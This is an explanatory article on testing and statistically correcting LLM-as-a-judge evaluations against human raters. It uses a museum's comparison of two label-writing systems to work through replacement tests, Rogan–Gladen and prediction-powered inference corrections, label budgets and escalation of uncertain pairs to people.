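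The most serious gap for the museum's purpose is that a judge can pass the test and still favour one system. Suppose the panel's majority prefers A's label on 15 of the 30 pairs and B's on the other 15. Ten of the 30 pairs split three to two, five in each direction. A judge that follows the majority on the 20 clearer pairs but chooses A on all ten close ones gives A a win rate of 67% instead of 50%.

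This judge never loses to any rater in the alternative annotator test, because siding with the minority on a three-to-two split only produces ties. AltRA-Test doesn't penalise it either, because on those splits it disagrees with three of the five raters (60%), and two raters chosen at random also disagree 60% of the time. The museum therefore still has to count how many disagreements favour each system.

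Finally, a pass applies only to the question and the kind of output tested. In Calderon and colleagues' study, all the LLMs that could read images passed when rating the colours of skin lesions, but they struggled with the lesions' shape. The museum therefore needs separate tests for which label is clearer and for whether a label contradicts the record. If it tests coins, pottery and paintings separately, it can follow Calderon and colleagues' advice to correct all the p-values together and report how many of the three the judge passed.

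### Is the test worth the cost?

Testing the judge on 100 objects with three raters takes 300 votes, twice as many as the museum's whole panel study. Those votes could answer the museum's question without the judge. If votes on the same object have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 votes are equivalent to about 188 independent votes. That is enough to detect a win rate of 62% with 90% power, provided raters' personal leanings are small.

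For a single choice between A and B, the museum should therefore use the votes. The test is worthwhile if the museum will keep comparing new versions of its system. If each comparison would otherwise take 150 votes, the test takes as much work as two comparisons and starts to save work from the third. The museum can also keep a few raters and use their votes to correct the judge's results, even if the judge fails the test.

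If the museum replaces its raters, it should publish the evidence for doing so, including who the raters were, their α, the margin and the reason for choosing it, and the number of items. Without the raters' α, readers can't tell whether the judge matched careful or careless raters.

The museum should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge model, the prompt or the question. A newer model doesn't necessarily agree more closely with people. In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-5's chat model agreed less with the human scorers (κ = 0.720) than the older Llama 3 70B did (κ = 0.811). The museum should also retest for a new type of object or a different audience. It should do the same when the labels being compared are much closer in quality, because a judge that passed the test on labels of very different quality may do worse on two good ones.

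Between tests, the raters can vote on about 30 randomly chosen pairs from each new comparison. That is enough to detect a drop in agreement from 80% to 50%, but not a drop from 80% to 70%.

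## How can a few human labels correct an LLM judge's results?

An LLM judge that fails a replacement test can still be useful if the museum measures and corrects for its errors. Suppose the judge has compared A and B on thousands of objects, seeing each pair once in random order, and picked B on 60% of them. The five raters then vote on a random sample of 100 of these pairs, and the majority vote on each pair becomes its human label.

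| | Judge picks B | Judge picks A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel picks B | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Panel picks A | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The judge agrees with the panel on 80 pairs, but 15 of its 20 errors favour B.

*Sensitivity* is how often the judge picks B when the panel picks B, here 45 out of 50, or 0.9. *Specificity* is how often the judge picks A when the panel picks A, here 35 out of 50, or 0.7. The terms come from medical testing, where they describe how well a test identifies sick and healthy people. Treating B as the "sick" case is arbitrary, and swapping A and B would swap the two rates.

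### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the share of all pairs on which the panel would pick B. The judge picks B on most of these pairs and, by mistake, on some of the others, so its own rate for B is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the museum's numbers, θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%, so the corrected result is a tie, although the judge's raw results favored B.

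Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and worked out when the raw rate is too high or too low. With these error rates, the raw rate for B is too high whenever B's true rate is below 75% and too low whenever it is above 75%, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct it.

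### Why the correction can be worse than the labels alone

The corrected rate is uncertain because the museum has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity. With unlimited judge verdicts, m₁ labelled pairs on which the panel picked B and m₀ on which it picked A, the variance is approximately

[θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / (sens + spec − 1)²

For the museum, the variance is (0.25 × 0.09/50 + 0.25 × 0.21/50) / 0.36 = 0.0042, so the standard error is 6.5 points and the 95% interval is 50% ± 13 points.

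The museum could have used the 100 human labels alone. This would also have given 50%, but with a narrower interval of ±10 points, so adding thousands of judge verdicts made the result less precise.

This happens because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labelled pairs only to estimate the judge's error rates. It leaves out the panel's choice of B in half of the randomly sampled pairs, which is direct evidence about θ. A more accurate judge offsets this lost information, and if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the interval shrinks to about ±7 points.

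When the contest is close and the judge's error rates are equal, the judge has to agree with the panel on at least 85% of pairs before this correction beats the labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

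### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts with the judge's average over all pairs and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones:

θ = judge's rate on all pairs + (panel's rate − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

For the museum, the corrected estimate is 60% + (50% − 60%) = 50%. The human labels correct the judge's average error without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the labelled pairs are a random sample, the result is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is. The 95% interval is about ±9 percentage points, slightly narrower than the interval from the labels alone.

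A tuned version, called PPI++, relies on the judge only as much as its verdicts deserve:

θ = panel's rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best λ is the panel's rate of picking B when the judge picked B, minus its rate when the judge picked A. Those rates are 75% (45 of 60 pairs) and 12.5% (5 of 40), so λ is 0.625, which narrows the interval to about ±8 points.

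The next table shows what the formulas give for 100 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts when A and B are truly tied, assuming the judge recognises wins for A and for B equally well. The last column gives the number of human labels needed to reach the same precision without a judge.

| Judge agrees with panel | Rogan–Gladen | Tuned PPI | Labels worth as much as 100 with tuned PPI |
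|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±22 points | ±9.0 points | 119 |
| 80% | ±13 points | ±7.8 points | 156 |
| 90% | ±7.4 points | ±5.9 points | 278 |
| 95% | ±4.7 points | ±4.3 points | 526 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that even plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled pairs are chosen at random and the judge makes any errors. They tested the methods on public votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with tuned PPI.

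One correction clearly performed best in those results, but they don't show that the judge helped. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with a combined sensitivity and specificity of 1.14 to 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing. In theory, tuning should prevent a weak judge from making the results worse, but a small sample makes λ and the interval harder to estimate.

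### How many labels are enough?

The museum's original 30 labelled pairs are too few for a precise estimate. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval is about ±14 points with tuned PPI, compared with ±18 with the labels alone and ±23 with Rogan–Gladen. For an interval of ±5 points, the museum would need about 240 labels with tuned PPI, 384 with the labels alone and 640 with Rogan–Gladen.

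Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 labels give an interval with a total width of less than 10 points. But the judge's rate in that example is 30% and its specificity is 0.7, which corresponds to a true rate of zero. The interval is narrower because the part below zero is cut off, and a close contest needs many more labels.

More judge verdicts help only up to a point. With 100 human labels, going from 1,000 to 10,000 verdicts barely changes the museum's interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. These intervals also cover only new objects judged by the same panel. Allowing for a different panel would widen them, as it does when the panel works without the judge.

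### Why a judge may at most halve the labels needed

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat tuned PPI when verdicts are yes-or-no and the labelled outputs are chosen at random. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, each human label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the museum's first example, ρ² is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6.

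They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model gets a positive score. On an exam, this means a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose 10 of 100 museum labels contradict the catalogue record. A judge flags five of those ten, plus five of the 90 sound labels. It agrees with the curator on 90% of labels, but half of its flags are wrong and it misses half of the errors. Here ρ² is about 0.20, so 100 curator checks combined with the judge's results give only about as much precision as 125 checks alone. A judge that flagged nothing would also agree with the curator on 90% of labels, but it would not reduce the number of checks needed.

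The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the museum's main question, because the judge's 80% agreement with the panel is well above the score it is estimating, B's true win rate of 50%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9, each human label would be worth 2.8 labels used without the judge. The limit matters more for the factual check, where most labels pass and the judge has to be right more often than the systems are to exceed it.

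In practice, judges rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, even where the theory allowed it. With GPT-4 judging MT-bench, the best possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two for all six chatbots. On MMLU exam questions, it exceeded two only when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Dorner and colleagues found somewhat larger savings when they used the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict. These judges are old, but the limit can still apply to newer ones because the models they evaluate have improved too.

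### When the labelled pairs differ from the rest

These corrections all assume that the labelled pairs are a random sample. If the museum's labels are instead left over from an earlier study, or cover only pottery, the corrections fail in different ways.

Rogan–Gladen still works if the panel's preference has changed but the judge's error rates have not. For example, the panel might prefer B on 80% of the labelled pottery pairs but on only 50% of the other objects, while the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. The judge would then pick B on 78% of the pottery pairs and 60% of the rest. Plain PPI would add 2 points to the judge's result for the other objects, because the judge is 2 points too low on pottery, even though that result is already 10 points too high.

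Plain PPI works if the average difference between judge and panel is the same on the labelled and unlabelled pairs, even if the judge's error rates differ. Suppose the panel prefers B on 50% of the labelled pairs and would prefer it on 40% of the rest. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on the labelled pairs and 0.8 on the rest, and its specificity is 0.7 on both. The judge then overestimates the preference for B by 10 percentage points on both sets.

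| What differs on the other pairs | True rate for B | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's preference only | 50% | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Preference and sensitivity, with the same average error | 40% | 33% | 40% | 44% |

Tuned PPI does worst in the first row because it relies most on the panel's average for the labelled pairs, which no longer applies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated this kind of shift and found that, of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

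The kind of shift that leaves PPI valid is harder to count on, since the museum would rarely have reason to expect two errors to keep balancing out. But constant error rates are also a strong assumption, because a judge usually makes more mistakes on close pairs. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore likely to change when the systems become more alike. The safest approach is to draw a fresh random sample of pairs from each new comparison.

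### Reusing error rates for another system

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every new system can make a comparison less accurate than the judge's raw verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged each answer as right or wrong. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

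The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures this with *Youden's J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true difference. PPI is unbiased over many random samples, so the error may have come from an unlucky sample of labelled questions.

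Checking J first doesn't catch every problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between their J values wasn't statistically significant. Yet correcting the results with shared error rates gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 8.9 points. Fiedler therefore treats J as a warning sign, not a test that a judge can pass, and recommends reporting it with its interval. The museum's J is 0.6, with an interval from about 0.45 to 0.75.

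### Choosing which pairs to label

The museum could also label 50 pairs on which the judge picked B and 50 on which it picked A, as long as the analysis accounts for this selection. In the example, the panel picks B on 75% of the first group and 12.5% of the second. Weighting these rates by how often the judge picked B and A overall gives the right answer, 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%.

Calculating sensitivity and specificity directly from the same 100 pairs would give the wrong answer. The sample contains too few pairs on which the judge picked B, so sensitivity appears to be 0.86 instead of 0.90, and specificity 0.78 instead of 0.70. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives 59.5%, which barely differs from the uncorrected result.

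Choosing pairs by the judge's confidence may save a few labels. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of the pairs where it is confident, which make up 60% of the total, and on 40% of the others, with errors balanced between A and B. For 100 labels, the best split is about 43 confident pairs and 57 uncertain ones. Plain PPI then gives an interval of ±8.7 points, compared with ±9.2 for a random sample, which is equivalent to saving about 11% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues likewise found that dividing outputs into groups before sampling rarely made a judge save more than half of the labels when evaluating strong models.

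Groups are more useful when the judge's errors differ between them. For example, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a version that lets a judge's reliability vary between groups. The museum could treat coins and pottery as separate groups, but splitting 100 labels across several groups would leave only rough estimates for each.

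Choosing more carefully which pairs the judge compares is no substitute for human labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested careful pair selection with a Llama judge that favoured elaborate outputs. With 120 comparisons, it raised the share of the best outputs found only from 50% to 51% unless the model also corrected for the judge's bias. That bias can't be detected from the judge's comparisons alone.

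### Sending uncertain pairs to people

A correction makes the estimate of the overall win rate more accurate but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. If the museum wants to hang the better label for each object, it can accept the LLM judge's verdicts given with high confidence and have people decide the rest.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose how confident an LLM judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. The user sets a target, such as agreeing with people on at least 85% of accepted verdicts. A script then tries confidence thresholds on a set of human-labelled pairs, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the judge's disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample. It stops when that limit passes 15% and chooses the last threshold before that point. If new pairs resemble the labelled ones,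 the chosen threshold meets the target with 90% probability.

LLMs tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it directly. Jung and colleagues instead gave the judge several different sets of past human choices as examples, as if each set came from a different annotator, and averaged its probabilities across the sets. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often it agreed with humans.

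One system started with a cheap model and moved to a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence was low. If the strongest model's confidence was also low, the system gave no verdict. On Chatbot Arena, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 85% agreement with people, it gave verdicts on 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. Without this filter, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs.

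People also disagreed more on the pairs that the system left out. On average, 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on the others. Asking one person to judge these pairs would therefore resolve little, but a panel could at least show how opinions are split.

Thirty labelled pairs are barely enough for this method. To guarantee 85% agreement with 90% confidence, the judge has to match the panel on at least 15 out of 15 accepted pairs, or on 24 out of 25.

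The guarantee also doesn't cover which system the remaining errors favour. If the judge decides 63% of the pairs and is wrong on 15% of those, always in B's favour, B's overall win rate is more than 9 points too high even if people decide every other pair. Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving out the uncertain pairs can add further bias, because one system may do better on those pairs than on the rest. To estimate a win rate, the museum should also have people vote on a random sample of the confident pairs, use PPI to correct the judge's win rate on the confident pairs, and combine the result with the panel's rate on the uncertain ones.

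### Combining many judges with a few human votes

The methods so far correct one win rate at a time. DIAL, the model by Cai and colleagues that separates order effects from preferences, can also use human votes to correct a ranking of many systems. It works in three steps:

1. It estimates a Bradley–Terry strength for every system from each judge's verdicts, after removing that judge's order effect.
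2. It looks for patterns in these strengths, namely one ranking that the judges broadly share and a few directions in which they disagree. One direction might separate judges that like brisk answers from judges that like detailed ones.
3. It assumes that human preferences are roughly a mixture of these patterns, and uses the human votes to find the mixture.

With 20 systems, human votes alone have to determine 19 differences in strength. With three patterns, they have to determine only three numbers. Cai and colleagues calculate how this affects the model's predictions of new human choices. With n human votes, N systems and d patterns, the expected extra prediction error is approximately

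human votes alone: (N − 1) / 2n

with the judges' patterns: d / 2n + Δ

Here Δ is the error that remains because human preferences don't fit the patterns exactly. With 100 votes, 20 systems and three patterns, the judges help as long as Δ is below 0.08. With 1,000 votes, Δ has to be below 0.008. More human votes reduce every term except Δ, so the model should rely on the judges less as votes accumulate. DIAL chooses how much to rely on them by leaving out one human vote at a time and checking how well the rest predict it.

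Cai and colleagues tested the model with over 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, and report that it needed fewer human votes to produce rankings that matched human preferences. It offers the museum little for now because two systems have only one difference in strength to estimate. Even a single pattern also requires estimating one number, so the method wouldn't reduce what the human votes have to determine. It would be useful if the museum wanted to rank 20 versions of its label writer.

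### When the human labels are noisy

The corrections treat the human labels as the truth. A single rater's vote is a noisy version of the panel's majority verdict, so it matters which of the two the museum wants to estimate.

Single votes are enough to estimate B's share of all votes, as in the original plan. PPI with randomly chosen pairs remains unbiased, although the noise in single votes lowers the judge's measured accuracy and reduces the number of votes the judge saves. If a vote matches the panel's majority 80% of the time, and its mismatches are independent of the judge's errors, the judge's sensitivity measured against single votes falls from 0.90 to 0.78 and its specificity from 0.70 to 0.58. Each vote is then worth about 1.16 votes without a judge, compared with 1.6 for each majority label.

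With or without a judge, single votes on new pairs are a better use of the raters' time than several votes on the same pair. With 500 votes, the museum could get majority labels on 100 pairs and an interval of about ±8 points, or single votes on 500 pairs and an interval of about ±4 points. These intervals don't account for the raters' personal leanings, which affect both designs.

Noisy labels do more damage when the museum reuses error rates on a new batch. Suppose it estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from single votes on the original pairs, and the panel's majority prefers B on 70% of the new pairs. The judge picks B on 72%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula adjusts to 83%. This is far above both the majority's 70% and B's 62% share of single votes. The formula overcorrects because the estimated error rates include the raters' noise as well as the judge's errors. Rogan–Gladen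 therefore loses its main advantage, the ability to handle a change in preference.

One response is to require reliable labels first. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a protocol for deciding whether a company should use an AI system, combines PPI with a minimum κ of 0.6 on each quality. If agreement is lower, the evaluators rewrite the grading instructions. This minimum suits questions such as whether a source supports a claim, but it would rule out the museum's question if its raters' α is only 0.30.

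Another response is to estimate the raters' errors too. BayesJudge, the model by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, estimates how often each rater reports "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true verdict. It has no outside source for the truth, so it starts by assuming that raters are more likely to report the true verdict than any particular alternative. The method also needs a tie option, because forced choices can't show how many pairs the raters found equally good.

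*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects results by comparing several imperfect sets of labels, without treating any of them as the truth. Such methods generally have to assume something about how the errors in different sets are related. This is a serious problem for LLM judges because they often make the same mistakes.

If the raters share a bias, such as a taste for confident wording, PPI will move the judge's win rate towards theirs, and more votes will make the result more precise but no less biased. If the museum has a few verdicts from a curator who checked each museum label against the record, it can treat them as the truth and the raters' votes as the cheap measurement. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit on LLM judges also applies to crowd workers, so if the raters are right no more often than the museum labels are, their votes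 can at most halve the number of checks the curator has to make.
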